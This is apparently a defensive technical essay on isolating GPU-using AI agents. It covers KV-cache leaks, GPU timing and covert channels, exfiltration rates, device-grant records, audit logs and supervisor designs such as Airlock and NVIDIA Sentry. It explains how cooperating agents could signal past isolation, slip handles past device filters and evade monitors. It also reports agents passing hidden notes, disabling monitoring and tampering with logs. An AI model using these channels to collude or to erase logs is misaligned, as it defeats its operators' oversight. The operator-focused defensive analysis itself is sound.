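An endpoint prevents an agent from accessing the driver directly, but it usually handles the agent's prompts in the same server process as other users' prompts, with one GPU page table and one set of device handles. When that process reuses memory from Alice's prompt for Bob's, the driver detects no change of owner, so nothing triggers it to clear the memory. Frameworks such as PyTorch also keep freed GPU memory for reuse, so the driver may not be notified when Alice's data is no longer needed.

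In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a leak inside vLLM, a widely used model server. They used a known flaw in versions before 0.8.0 to run their own code in the server, then replaced the function that looks up each request's part of the KV cache. The replacement always returned the first user's part. When two simulated users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both received a reply beginning "Hello, Alice!".

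Clearing memory would not have prevented this, because Alice's data was still in use. The GPU ran its normal programs with the wrong addresses, and all the addresses belonged to the same process. A software bug can have a similar effect even without an attacker. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching error let some users see the titles of other people's chats.

### GIFT's record of who owns each piece of memory

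GIFT, the defence that Shi and colleagues built, takes control of the GPU away from the model server. A small program called the monitor runs in its own virtual machine and has sole access to the GPU. The model server still schedules requests but handles only encrypted text.

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
2. The server groups requests into batches and asks the monitor to run a particular GPU program on them.
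3. The monitor checks that the program is on its approved list and that running it would not mix two users' data.
4. It decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU, starts the program and records who owns the output.
5. It encrypts each result with the owner's key before returning it to the server.

In the attack on vLLM, the third step should stop the server from using Alice's cache to answer Bob. The monitor also blocks programs from reading GPU memory that has no recorded owner, and it deletes the ownership record when memory is released. Leftover values may still be on the card, but approved programs cannot read that memory until new data has replaced them. GIFT therefore protects against leftover data in main memory without the extra work of overwriting it.

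Tracking ownership is normally slow. An earlier system that added tracking instructions to GPU programs made them 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT works out in advance how data moves through each approved program, and relies on the fact that a whole row of a matrix usually belongs to one user. For a program that adds fixed values to 8 rows of 4,096 numbers, tracking each of the seven relevant instructions for every number would take 229,376 operations, whereas GIFT needs 17. The CPU does this work while the GPU runs earlier programs.

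On NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced throughput by up to 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, another model server. It used up to 1.24 extra CPU cores and less than 130 megabytes of memory. A version for confidential VMs reduced throughput by up to 10.7%, mainly because of NVIDIA's encrypted transfers.

This overhead is low enough for a commercial service, but GIFT takes considerable work to set up. Developers have to write the data-flow rules partly by hand, and the current library covers 29 families of GPU programs. If a program's source code is unavailable, they have to infer its rule from samples, and the inferred rule might miss a leak. GIFT also does not cover timing signals.

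Shi and colleagues justify trusting NVIDIA's software by stating that CUDA has had no public CVEs in the past decade. This is hard to reconcile with the flaws listed in NVIDIA's driver bulletins, since the monitor depends on that driver. But the monitor makes those flaws harder to reach, because a compromised server can send it only 32 types of request and cannot contact the driver directly.

GIFT suits agents that need answers from a model, but not agents that write GPU code, because the monitor rejects any program it has not already analysed. An operator who cannot adopt GIFT can run a separate server process for each user whose data must stay private, and rely on the driver to clear memory between processes. Each process normally needs its own copy of the weights, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, so a 24-gigabyte card has room for only one process.

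## Timing channels between workloads and the limits of partitioning

A process can learn about other workloads without reading any of their memory. When two workloads share hardware or software, one sometimes has to wait for the other, and a program can detect the wait by timing its own work. This unintended signal is called a side channel. If the two workloads cooperate, one can deliberately cause delays that the other reads as ones and zeros, which creates a covert channel. Device grants and page tables don't prevent either channel, because both programs stay within their permissions.

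### What each way of sharing divides

An operator can keep two GPU workloads apart to four degrees, and each leaves something in common through which a signal might pass.

| Arrangement | Separate for each workload | Still common to both |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the compute units | The GPU's caches, memory and scheduler, the driver and the host |
| MPS | Some of the computing capacity, at the same moment | The caches, memory bandwidth, the driver and the host |
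| MIG | Compute units, level-2 (L2) cache, memory controllers and memory channels | The link to the host, some GPU-wide circuits, the host, and the driver if both run in containers |
| Whole separate GPUs | Everything on the card | Host memory, sometimes NVLink or a PCIe switch, and the driver if both run in containers |

Earlier attacks used the L2 cache, which sits between the compute units and the GPU's main memory, more than any other part of the GPU. Under time-slicing and MPS, one program can push another's data out of this cache and then detect the change by timing. MIG gives each partition its own section of the cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, tested this on an H100 and found that ordinary reads and writes in one partition never displaced data in another.

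### Turns of two milliseconds

Time-slicing leaks information about a program through the length of its turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that NVIDIA's scheduler lets a program run for at most about 2 milliseconds before another gets its turn, and that a program with less to do finishes sooner. They ran an empty loop that needed 2.5 milliseconds of running time, too long for one turn, so the scheduler ran the neighbouring program partway through it. If the loop finished after 3.2 milliseconds, of which 0.2 was overhead, the neighbour had run for 0.5 milliseconds. By repeating the loop, they recorded the lengths of the neighbour's successive turns.

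This record was enough to identify which of 20 image-recognition models the neighbour was training. The average F1 score, which penalises both false and missed identifications, was 94.4% across three generations of consumer GPUs. The score dropped to about 50% in the worst case when other programs were running, but random guessing would be right only about 5% of the time.

The same method identified which of 200 websites the Chrome browser was drawing, and its first guess was correct 92% of the time. An agent on a personal computer could work out which site the user had opened, even without network access or permission to read the browser's files. Kim and colleagues don't expect the attack to work from inside a web page, because the browser controls how GPU code is compiled and what timers it can use. Those restrictions don't apply to an agent that runs its own CUDA programs.

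Under MPS, CUDA programs don't take turns, so the method doesn't work between them. But graphics programs can't join MPS, so they still take turns with the programs that have joined. The researchers identified websites as accurately with MPS on as with it off.

When the researchers reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. It recommended that users with highly sensitive work use MIG or confidential computing to avoid ordinary GPU sharing with untrusted workloads. MIG stops this attack as long as the attacker can't start a program inside the victim's partition, but it has timing channels of its own.

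### Memory barriers and the divided cache

A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a GPU finish earlier memory operations before starting later ones. Although MIG stores each partition's data in a separate section of the L2 cache, Gu, Levine and colleagues found that a barrier in one partition also affects the other partitions' sections, where it slows some reads by about 0.7%.

Few programs use barriers directly, but on an H100 the driver issues them whenever a program launches a CUDA kernel. A language model launches thousands of kernels to produce an answer, and their timing depends on the model. By timing its own reads, a program in another partition identified which of 20 models was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from one of those models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, it also determined the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.

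The length result assumes that the model handles one request at a time. With several requests in a batch, an attacker could see that some answers had finished but not whose they were. Gu, Levine and colleagues consider unbatched requests common on MIG partitions because services with many users normally need more of a GPU.

Used as a covert channel, the barriers carried up to 1.57 kilobits per second. The rate dropped by about half when two other workloads each launched 3,000 kernels a second. The covert channel also worked on the older A100 and A30, but the attacks on language models did not, because kernel launches on those GPUs did not produce barriers. NVIDIA told the researchers that Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which weakens the signal, but gave no details of any fix for Hopper.

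Other researchers had already found gaps in MIG. On Ampere GPUs, partitions shared the last level of the GPU's address-translation cache, and NVIDIA states that Hopper fixes this. Miao, Zhang and colleagues built channels between partitions using parts of the GPU outside the compute units (*Veiled Pathways*, 2024). One channel uses the PCIe link to the host, which all partitions share, although that link carries little traffic when a model fits in GPU memory.

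AMD's MI300X has a partitioning feature similar to MIG. Gu, Levine and colleagues had no access to an MI300X, so they could not test whether its partitioning leaks in the same way.

### PAGE404 on the Grace Hopper GH200

The GH200 combines a 72-core Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but the system moves heavily used data into the GPU's own memory to save time. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) showed that this mechanism carries signals between MIG partitions.

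A page normally moves as follows.

1. A counter in the GPU records accesses to a 2-megabyte region of host memory.
2. At 256 accesses, the GPU sends the driver a notification.
3. The driver works through its queue of notifications and page faults, and decides where the data should go.
4. The GPU copies the 64-kilobyte page that the program used last, and later accesses become faster.

MIG does not divide the counters or the driver's queue between partitions. The GPU has only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and reassigns them when programs use more regions than it can track. The researchers used one partition to bring a page close to the threshold, then used several hundred other pages from another partition. The first page often failed to move because the GPU had given its counter to a different region. The result was the same with MIG on and off.

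To send a message, the sender either displaces the receiver's counter or does nothing. The receiver finishes its 256 accesses and checks whether its page has moved. This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. When the sender and receiver used two sets of counters, it carried 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors.

The other channel uses the driver's queue. A page normally moves within 20 to 30 further accesses, but takes longer if the driver is busy with another partition's requests. Cooperating programs sent about 8,100 bits per second this way, with a 4% error rate. Only about half the attempts worked, because neither program could control how busy the driver was.

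The delay in the driver also gave away what an unsuspecting neighbour was running.

| What the attacker tried to identify | Result |
|---|---|
| One of 25 CUDA programs | F1 score of about 94% |
| One of 20 language models | F1 score of up to 94% |
| One of the same 20 models, after training the classifier on another provider's GH200 | 72% correct |
| One of 25 CPU benchmark programs, with no GPU work by the neighbour | F1 score of up to 89% |

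The CPU result is the most surprising. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute it to a lock that the driver must take before reading a process's memory map. Linux gives each process its own memory-map lock, so it isn't obvious how one user's CPU program would delay another user's page. The measurements may be right even if this explanation is incomplete.

The paper also reports that an attacker can estimate the total number of tokens in a prompt and its answer to within 4.6 tokens on average. It calls this total "prompt length", which is misleading. The test used 20 prompts of 8 to 18 tokens, with answers of 9 to 128 tokens, so nearly all the variation came from the answers. It was also limited to one small model, Gemma 3 1B, handling one request at a time. The experiment supports a claim about the length of a response, but gives little reason to think that an attacker could measure the length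 of a prompt.

### NVIDIA's reply to PAGE404

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse and that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, the type of connection that joins the GH200's CPU and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share a physical NVLink connection. They add that on a machine with several GH200s, users could still delay one another through the driver.

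NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse. The researchers describe their demonstrations as mainly coarse-grained, and no demonstration recovered any text. NVIDIA's remark about NVLink is weaker, because the signals came from the counters and the driver. But the researchers demonstrated the attack only between partitions of a single GH200, so their point about machines with several GH200s is still a prediction.

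Coarseness also matters much less for a covert channel. A sender that chooses its own signal can send a password one bit at a time, even if the receiver can distinguish only "moved" from "did not move".

NVIDIA's two replies are also hard to reconcile. It recommended MIG to people worried about time-slicing, then declined to treat a leak through MIG as a security issue. On a GH200, a customer has no stricter way than MIG to share the GPU, because NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support Arm machines. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each partition its own group of counters and its own share of the driver's time. An operator can't add separate counters to an existing chip, so the practical alternative is to give each user a whole GPU.

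### Two GPUs and one memory controller

Even whole GPUs depend on the host's memory. In November 2026, Song and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU could detect activity on another GPU in the same machine, without special permissions or an NVLink connection between the GPUs. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads.

The signal comes from the IOMMU's address lookups. A GPU that repeatedly writes to the same few pages needs only the translations already in the IOMMU's cache. If it writes to many different pages, the cache can't hold all the translations, so the IOMMU looks up the missing ones in tables in host memory. These lookups slow the attacker's reads because both go through the memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to the memory chips.

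Several experiments support this explanation. The attacker did not slow down when the victim GPU wrote 4 gigabytes per second to a small area, but spreading writes at the same rate over a large area added about 80 nanoseconds to each of the attacker's reads. The delay stopped growing once the area reached around 24 megabytes. It disappeared with the IOMMU turned off and returned with it turned back on. The two GPUs used separate IOMMU units with separate caches, so they were not competing for cached translations.

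The researchers could turn the IOMMU off on only one of their three machines, and they did not observe the lookups directly. Turning the IOMMU off may also have changed something else about how the GPU reaches memory. The evidence that the signal depends on the IOMMU is therefore strong for that workstation but less certain for the other two machines.

The evidence about the memory controller is more direct. On a server with two CPUs, each with its own memory, a victim using the same controller as the attacker added 336 nanoseconds to the attacker's reads, from a baseline of 845. A victim using the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds, because its traffic did not wait in the same queue as the attacker's reads.

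### Answer lengths and refusals

The cross-GPU channel is slow. Cooperating programs sent 512 random bits at 20 bits per second without an error, and three shorter repeats had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, the error rate was about 9%.

Against a language model, the attacker measures how long each burst of activity lasts. Longer answers take longer to generate, so the duration indicates the length. When the researchers set the answer lengths themselves, the rank correlation between the estimated and true lengths was 0.99, where 1 would mean that the attacker had put every answer in the right order. When a model could also end its answers naturally, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80.

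Some models refuse a forbidden request in one short sentence, so a brief burst of activity can reveal a refusal. On a small Qwen2.5 model, the attacker told refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.955, where guessing would score 0.5. On a larger Qwen2.5 model, the attacker scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and a third run failed. The method was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and did not work on Mistral-7B, which mostly answered the forbidden requests at full length.

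A successful refusal attack lets the attacker learn that the model refused a request from someone on the next GPU. The attacker doesn't learn what the request was, but in a service with few users, the time of the request might be enough to identify who sent it.

The attack also needs favourable conditions:

- The victim has to write to host memory steadily, at more than about 2 gigabytes per second. This happens when a model is too big for its GPU and keeps some of its weights in host memory.
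- Host memory must already be busy, or the attacker has to create the load, which an operator could notice.
- Requests have to be a couple of seconds apart. Closer together, they merge into one burst.
- The attacker has to find the start and end of each request. In tests on the three larger models, this failed for three of nine fresh victim processes.

Song and colleagues found no leak in a standard production setup, vLLM with LMCache, which moves the KV cache to host memory. The attacker did no better than chance in any of the four configurations tested, probably because the traffic came in short bursts with a low average rate. The researchers also concede that, for sorting answers into short, medium and long, the timing signal was mostly no better than a simple measure of how busy the victim's GPU was.

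These limits make the attack a poor way to spy on a busy commercial service. They give less protection to a small team that runs an oversized model on a shared server, with one person using it at a time.

### Placing workloads on separate controllers

On a two-CPU server, an operator can give the agent a GPU and host memory attached to one CPU and run sensitive workloads on the other. The operator has to restrict the agent's memory as well as its GPU, because an agent that can allocate memory attached to the other CPU can probably put its timing buffer next to a sensitive workload's data.

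The arrangement provides only as many separate areas as there are controllers. If the eight-GPU server has two CPUs with four GPUs attached to each, the agent's GPU shares a controller with three others. The operator then has to leave those three idle, give them to the agent's team, or use them for work that isn't confidential. A machine with one CPU may not have a second controller.

Alternatively, the victim can hide its pattern by always touching the same amount of memory. In Song and colleagues' test, a constant 256-megabyte area reduced accuracy from 0.96 to 0.47, no better than guessing, for an attacker that had retrained against the defence. Nobody has measured how much this would slow a production service or increase its energy use. The victim's owner has to apply this defence, whereas the operator controls placement.

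### NVLink and performance counters

A direct connection between GPUs makes a much faster channel. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) sent about 70.6 kilobits per second between two GPUs over NVLink, with an error rate of 4.78%. That is more than eight times the rate of PAGE404's single-set channel between two partitions of one GPU, so moving a workload to a separate GPU does not always reduce leakage. The tests used older P100 and V100 systems, and newer links have more bandwidth and are harder to congest. Still, the result is another reason to put different users' GPUs in separate NVLink partitions.

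*NVBleed* also found that ordinary users could read NVIDIA's NVLink traffic counters, which revealed information about other people's programs. According to Kim and colleagues, NVIDIA has restricted most GPU performance counters to administrators since 2018, when researchers used them to recover keystrokes and identify websites. Another team later got around the restriction by installing an older driver in its own virtual machine. The driver enforces the restriction, so an agent that controls its VM's driver may be able to lift it.

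The restriction is still worth keeping, because counters give an attacker a cleaner signal than a clock does, but it doesn't close the newer channels. Gu, Levine and colleagues first noticed the barriers with NVIDIA's profiler, which needs privileged access, and then found an instruction whose timing revealed them to an ordinary user. The time-slicing attack, PAGE404 and the cross-GPU attack also need only a clock.

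An agent that tunes GPU code has to time its programs, so removing the clock is not an option. A less precise clock would hinder some attacks, but Kim and colleagues expect attackers to find other ways to measure time.

### Sending a key, a note or a gigabyte

The speeds matter most when two agents cooperate. Suppose one agent can read a secret but has no network access, and another on the same machine has network access but can't read the secret. The time the first needs to pass data to the second is the data's size in bits divided by the channel's rate. At 20 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 12.8 seconds. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so at 8,500 bits per second it takes about 941,000 seconds, or 11 days.

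| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 6,000-character note | 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory, between two GPUs | 20 | 12.8 seconds | 40 minutes | Almost 13 years |
| Memory barriers, between MIG partitions | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 31 seconds | 59 days |
| Access counters, between MIG partitions | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 6 seconds | 11 days |
| NVLink, between two GPUs | 70,590 | 0.004 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 31 hours |

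These times do not account for errors or the time the agents need to synchronise. With 1.5% of bits wrong, a 256-bit key would arrive with about four errors, so the sender would have to repeat it or add an error-correcting code. Even if the transfer took ten times as long, every channel in the table could still easily carry the key.

Stealing the 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model would take five months at 8,500 bits per second, and both agents would have to hold their partitions throughout. At the NVLink rate it would take about 18 days, which two agents could manage on a machine that nobody monitored.

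### When these channels matter

Unlike a driver flaw, a timing channel doesn't give an agent control of anything, so an operator with limited time should deal with the driver, the IOMMU and unneeded devices first. Timing channels hardly matter on a machine that runs one agent and holds nobody else's work, because the agent has no one to spy on or signal.

Timing channels also matter little while agents have easier ways to communicate. OpenAI's agents left each other notes on a package server, which was far simpler than signalling through hardware. If two agents can write to the same file store, closing a timing channel of 20 bits per second won't stop them from communicating.

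Closing such channels matters most when the operator depends on agents not communicating. For instance, one agent may be checking another's work, or may hold credentials that the other must not have. A few bits are enough to pass on "approve this" or a short password. According to the headline of AppSo's article on OpenAI's sandboxes, two isolated AIs passed each other messages through a CPU cache, so operators can't safely assume that agents won't look for such channels.

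Timing channels pose less risk to a neighbouring workload that isn't deliberately communicating through them, unless the name of its model, the length of its answers or its refusals are confidential. Such leaks could matter to a hospital, but not to a team running public benchmarks.

Monitoring is unlikely to catch a careful attacker. Kim and colleagues point out that detectors usually look for heavy use of a shared resource, but their attack runs an almost empty loop. MIG also gives each partition its own performance counters, so monitoring one partition won't reveal an attacker in another. The operator would have to monitor the whole GPU from the host.

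Separate servers are the safest choice for agents that must not communicate, because none of these GPU channels crosses between machines. An operator with only one server can run the agents at different times. On a GH200, the operator should let the GPU go completely idle between agents. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the access counters keep their values after a process ends, and that the driver clears them only when a new process starts on an otherwise idle GPU.

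## Showing and recording which device an agent holds

To run two agents on one GPU at different times, an operator has to know when the first has stopped using it. An operator who asks "Which agent has this GPU?" may mean which agent was granted it, which can open it now, which has it open now, or what an agent has been doing with it, and each of these questions can have a different answer.

Suppose the container tune-17 had a grant for one GPU until 18:00, and the operator checks at 18:05.

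| Question | Answer at 18:05 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator grant? | One GPU, until 18:00 | The grant record |
| What can the agent open now? | No GPU | File permissions and the device filter |
| What does it have open now? | The same GPU, through a handle it opened at 14:02 | The process's list of open files |
| What has it done with the GPU? | Kept it busy since 17:30 | Usage figures from the driver |

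All four answers can be true at once. An operator who checked only the grant and the permissions would conclude that the GPU was free. Usage figures alone can also mislead, because an agent can hold a handle for hours without running anything.

### Grant records in Kubernetes

When Kubernetes allocates a device through Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), it records the result in a resource claim. *KEP-4381*, a design document for the feature, explains that the scheduler stores its choice in the API server, the service that handles requests to read or change the cluster's records. Because the device's driver then uses the stored result to give the pod its device, the claim is better evidence than a note someone writes afterwards. The announcement of version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026) also describes a field where the driver can report the status of each allocated device.

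Kubernetes deletes a resource claim generated from a template when its pod ends, so an operator who investigates later needs the API server's audit log. Kubernetes writes this log only if an administrator supplies an audit policy. The policy needs to cover resource claims at the "Request" level or higher, because the "Metadata" level records that the scheduler updated a claim but omits the contents of the update, which include the device's name.

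Device plugins, the older method, leave a weaker record. The API server stores a pod's request for one GPU, but the kubelet on the machine picks the card, so the audit log can't show which of eight GPUs the pod received. The operator has to query the kubelet while the pod is running. In Kubernetes 1.37, a pod that requests a GPU the older way can get one through DRA without any change to its specification, which makes the fuller record easier to get.

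Both records list only granted access, so neither covers a container that someone starts with Docker on the same machine or a process that has access to the GPU by default.

An agent may also need to know which device it has. Under the network policy that Podala Narasimha proposes, the agent's pod cannot reach the API server to look up its own claim. Kubernetes' *KEP-5304* describes a safer way to provide this information. The driver supplies details such as the device's PCIe address, and Kubernetes writes them to JSON files inside the container. Each container receives details only for the device requests it uses. Kubernetes' *Access DRA Device Metadata* lists the feature as alpha, an early test stage, in version 1.36. The files only describe the device, so an agent gains no access by editing them. They can become outdated because the driver supplies the details when it prepares the device.

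### Permissions and open handles

File permissions alone don't show which devices an agent can open, because the device filter may also refuse access. In the newer version of control groups, the filter is a program, so an administrator who extracts it has to interpret instructions rather than read a list of devices. Trying to open each device file from inside the sandbox is more dependable, provided the test runs with the agent's user, groups and privileges. The operator needs to run the test because a hostile agent could lie about the result.

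An agent's failure to open a GPU does not prove that it lacks a handle to that GPU. Linux lets one process send an open handle to another through a Unix socket, a local connection between programs. The device filter checks attempts to open a file but does not check handles received this way, so a helper outside the sandbox could give the agent a working handle to the GPU.

To find open handles, an administrator can look in /proc, a directory where Linux lists information about running processes. Each process has a subdirectory called fd with a link for every open handle. The common tools lsof and fuser use these links. Without root, they may report nothing for a GPU that another user has open, so an operator could easily conclude that the GPU is free.

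Even with root, a search for file names can miss a device:

- A container may use a different name for the device file, so the administrator should compare device numbers.
- A program can map some of the device's memory into its own address space, close the handle and keep using the mapping. The administrator also has to check the process's "maps" file.
- A handle in transit through a socket does not appear in any process's list until the recipient collects it.
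- A process may open and close the device between two searches.

The sandbox affects which process holds the device handle on the host. Under gVisor, the sentry holds the handle to the host's driver, not the agent's program. With passthrough, the hypervisor has the VFIO file open, and it is hard to tell from the host which program inside the virtual machine (VM) is using the GPU. In both cases, the handle still identifies the sandbox or VM, which is enough if access was granted to the sandbox or VM as a whole.

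### Usage figures, audit rules and eBPF

NVIDIA's nvidia-smi lists the processes using each GPU and how much GPU memory each one uses. Inside a container, the list is often empty even when the GPU is busy, because the container has its own process IDs. An optional accounting mode keeps each process's peak memory and average utilisation after the process ends. It holds a limited number of records, overwrites the oldest when full, and loses them all when the driver unloads.

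NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects more detailed measurements, such as how busy the matrix units are and how much data crosses PCIe. Most of these cover a whole GPU or MIG partition, so they can't distinguish between two programs that share it. With passthrough, the measurements come from the driver inside the VM, and an agent that controls the VM can falsify them. A server's management controller can often read a GPU's power use without that driver, and this reading would expose an agent that reported an idle GPU while running it at full power.

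Linux's audit system can log each attempt to open a device file, including failed attempts, with the time and the process responsible. It catches brief openings that a search of /proc misses. A rule for /dev/nvidia3 on the host can miss attempts from a container that has its own copy of the device file, so the rule should match the device number. The rule also won't log when a process receives an open handle through a socket. If events arrive faster than the audit system can handle them, the kernel may drop some.

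An eBPF program is a small program that an administrator loads into the kernel to run at chosen events. When attached to the GPU driver's ioctl function, it can record which commands a process sends and copy some of their parameters. Podala Narasimha lists two eBPF tools, Tetragon and Falco, for monitoring agents on Kubernetes. An operator who used either tool to record NVIDIA's commands would still have to interpret them, and their parameter layouts can change between driver versions.

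Both methods miss most of the computation, because a program can start work on the GPU through mapped memory without another system call. An hour with no new events could mean the GPU was idle or ran at full speed throughout.

| Source | What an agent can read about itself without root | What requires more privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes records | Metadata files, if the cluster provides them | The audit log, and claims unless an administrator allows access |
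| File permissions | The owner and mode of device files in its sandbox | Device files in other users' containers |
| Device filter | Whether an attempt to open a file succeeds | The rules in the newer version |
| /proc | Its own handles and memory mappings | Those of other users' processes |
| nvidia-smi | Usually its GPU memory, with gaps inside containers | Turning on accounting mode |
| DCGM | Whatever the administrator's service makes available | Many hardware counters |
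| Audit rules and eBPF | Nothing, normally | Loading the rules or programs and collecting events |

### A broker that answers questions about grants

None of the sources that an unprivileged agent can read shows who approved its grant or when it ends. A broker can provide this information. A broker is a trusted service outside the agent that holds the privilege to grant and withdraw devices. (OpenShell uses the same word for an unprivileged process inside the sandbox, which has nearly the opposite role.)

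In a simple design, the agent can send the broker only two kinds of request, one to list its own grants and one to get a device.

1. The agent sends a request through a local socket.
2. The broker gets the caller's process number from the kernel and uses it to identify the container. It ignores any identity that the agent puts in the message.
3. If the agent asked for its grants, the broker returns a read-only copy.
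4. If the agent asked for a device, the broker checks the operator's policy and asks a person for approval where the policy requires it.
5. The broker sends a record of the grant to a log on another machine and waits for confirmation.
6. It then gives the container access to the device and tells the agent.

If the broker crashes between the last two steps, the log contains a grant that the agent never received. That is less serious than an agent holding a device with no record of it. The broker can also regularly compare its grants with the handles in the host's /proc and alert the operator to any handle without a current grant.

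The broker is also a risk, because it is a privileged program that accepts messages from an untrusted agent. Limiting it to two request types and a few short fields makes its code much easier to check than a GPU driver's. The agent should not be able to edit the policy, ask about other agents' grants or write directly to the log.

A record for the agent tuning GPU code might look like this. All the values are invented except the driver version.

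| Field | Sample value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Container tune-17, instance 4f2c91, working for user mokafor | The broker, from the kernel and the container runtime |
| Device identifier | GPU-8f1c2a7e-31d0-4b6e-9c55-0a7be2d4f613 | The driver |
| Partition | None, whole GPU | The driver |
| Permitted operations | Run computations, no repartitioning | The operator's policy |
| Driver version | 620.73.04 | The driver |
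| Purpose | "Speed up the attention kernel, ticket 812" | The agent |
| Approver | User rlindqvist | The broker's approval system |
| Start | 8 December 2026, 14:00 UTC | The broker's clock |
| Expiry | 8 December 2026, 18:00 UTC, or when the container exits | The operator's policy |

The subject includes the person the agent is working for. Podala Narasimha lists ten threats, one of which is that nobody can trace an action to the request, prompt and approval behind it, and recommends access tokens that identify both the user and the agent. The container's instance number is also necessary, because an operator may later reuse the name tune-17.

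When a new security bulletin comes out, an operator can use the recorded driver version to find every agent that had access to a vulnerable driver. With passthrough, the version would come from the VM's own driver, so the record should mark it as unverified. The host can instead record firmware measurements from attestation.

The purpose field is also unverified. It helps a reviewer compare what the agent asked to do with what it did, but a hostile agent can write anything there. If the operator uses a language model to review the log, the field could contain a prompt injection.

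### Keeping the log beyond the agent's reach

An agent that exploits the GPU driver may gain control of the host's kernel, and with it the audit system, the eBPF programs and the contents of /proc. It could then delete the record of how it got in, or hide an open handle from every program on the machine. Abdollahi and colleagues write that audits after recent escapes found that agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

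The broker and the monitoring tools should therefore send each record off the machine as soon as they produce it, to a store where the machine can add entries but not change or delete them. An attacker who later takes over the machine can send false records but cannot erase the earlier ones. The attacker can also stop sending records, so the store needs a way to detect whether a machine has stopped reporting or has no activity to report.

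Airlock implements these ideas and keeps the supervisor in a separate confidential VM from the agent. A program in the supervisor's VM keeps a log, called the agent ledger, of the policies in force, decisions about files, connections that the agent opens, and all connections and name look-ups that leave the supervisor's VM. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one.

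If the chain were stored only on the machine, an attacker who controlled the supervisor could rebuild all of it with false records. The program therefore sends its latest records and a hash that covers them, every two seconds by default, to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but does not change old ones. When nothing is happening, it also sends a signal every ten seconds, so that a missing signal reveals a fault or an attack.

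Each entry can hold up to 8,192 bytes of records. If some records do not fit, the entry includes a count of them, and the hash still covers them. An attacker who took over the supervisor could delete the local copies of these omitted records but could not hide that they had existed. The attacker might also suppress records of file accesses, ordinary web requests and name look-ups from the last few seconds. Records of new encrypted web connections could not be suppressed this way, because the supervisor opens each connection only after the external service has confirmed its record.

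Waiting for confirmation added 259 milliseconds per connection. The agents opened an average of 14.6 such connections per task, which added 3.8 seconds. Recording file accesses added only 0.07 seconds per task. Turning on the ledger raised the average time for 12 types of task from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, or about 4%. Ordinary OpenShell in a single VM took 85.7 seconds, so Airlock and its ledger together added about 11%.

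These measurements come from a development board that imitates Arm's confidential computing in software, because no commercial processor with the feature was available. The same quarter-second delay should matter little for device grants. It is negligible when an agent will hold a GPU for four hours. It would be noticeable before every one-second benchmark, but the broker could approve and record a series of benchmarks together.

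### What Airlock does with assigned devices

Airlock gives a physical device to the supervisor, not to the agent. In the prototype, Abdollahi and colleagues passed the board's network card through to the supervisor's VM. On production hardware, they expect to use Arm's version of trusted device assignment, in which a VM checks a device's attestation before using it.

Airlock was not tested with a GPU, and none of its ledger's record types covers device grants. An operator could add such a record type fairly easily if the supervisor also acted as the broker. But if the agent's VM then received a GPU directly, the supervisor would record the grant but none of the work done on the GPU. Even without a GPU, Airlock does not promise "a complete trace of the agent's computations".

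Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, could take over the supervisor's work. They add that the agent must have no path around the DPU, and they cite NVIDIA's Sentry as a product that takes this approach.

### NVIDIA Sentry

*NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 28 September 2026) presents a design that combines OpenShell on a server's main processor with Sentry on a BlueField-4 DPU. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 21 October 2026) describes Sentry's two main components. DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's network traffic and checks requests against the operator's rules. DOCA Argus examines the server's memory from the DPU to identify what is running in the agent's container or VM.

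NVIDIA says that Sentry controls the agent's only path to its model, keeps tamper-evident records and stays trustworthy even if the host is compromised. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but keeping Sentry separate from the host is sound because an agent that takes over the host's kernel does not automatically control the DPU. The agent should therefore find it harder to delete records there. Examining memory is less dependable, because an attacker who controls the kernel can alter the data that Argus reads.

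NVIDIA also claims that Sentry can contain threats within milliseconds. This could be fast enough to stop an agent from sending out a large file, but not necessarily to protect the host. Once GPUThor controlled a GPU's page table, it gained root on the host in less than a millisecond. Buyers should ask NVIDIA which event it measures the containment time from, and what Sentry has blocked by the end of that time.

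When an agent has a GPU, a larger problem is that much of the GPU's activity never reaches the network. In an earlier post on its Vera Rubin systems, NVIDIA wrote that every compute and storage system, including the trays with GPUs, contains a BlueField-4 DPU. But according to WWT, a technology services company, data travelling between GPUs over NVLink within a rack does not cross a DPU. Commands from a program to a GPU in the same server don't need the network either.

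An agent with a GPU could also run a small language model on it, which would let the agent use a model without going through the DPU. NVIDIA's design has agents run on its Vera CPUs and reach their models through the DPU, so the design suits agents that only need a model endpoint. For agents that write GPU code, an operator would still need a broker and monitoring on the host.

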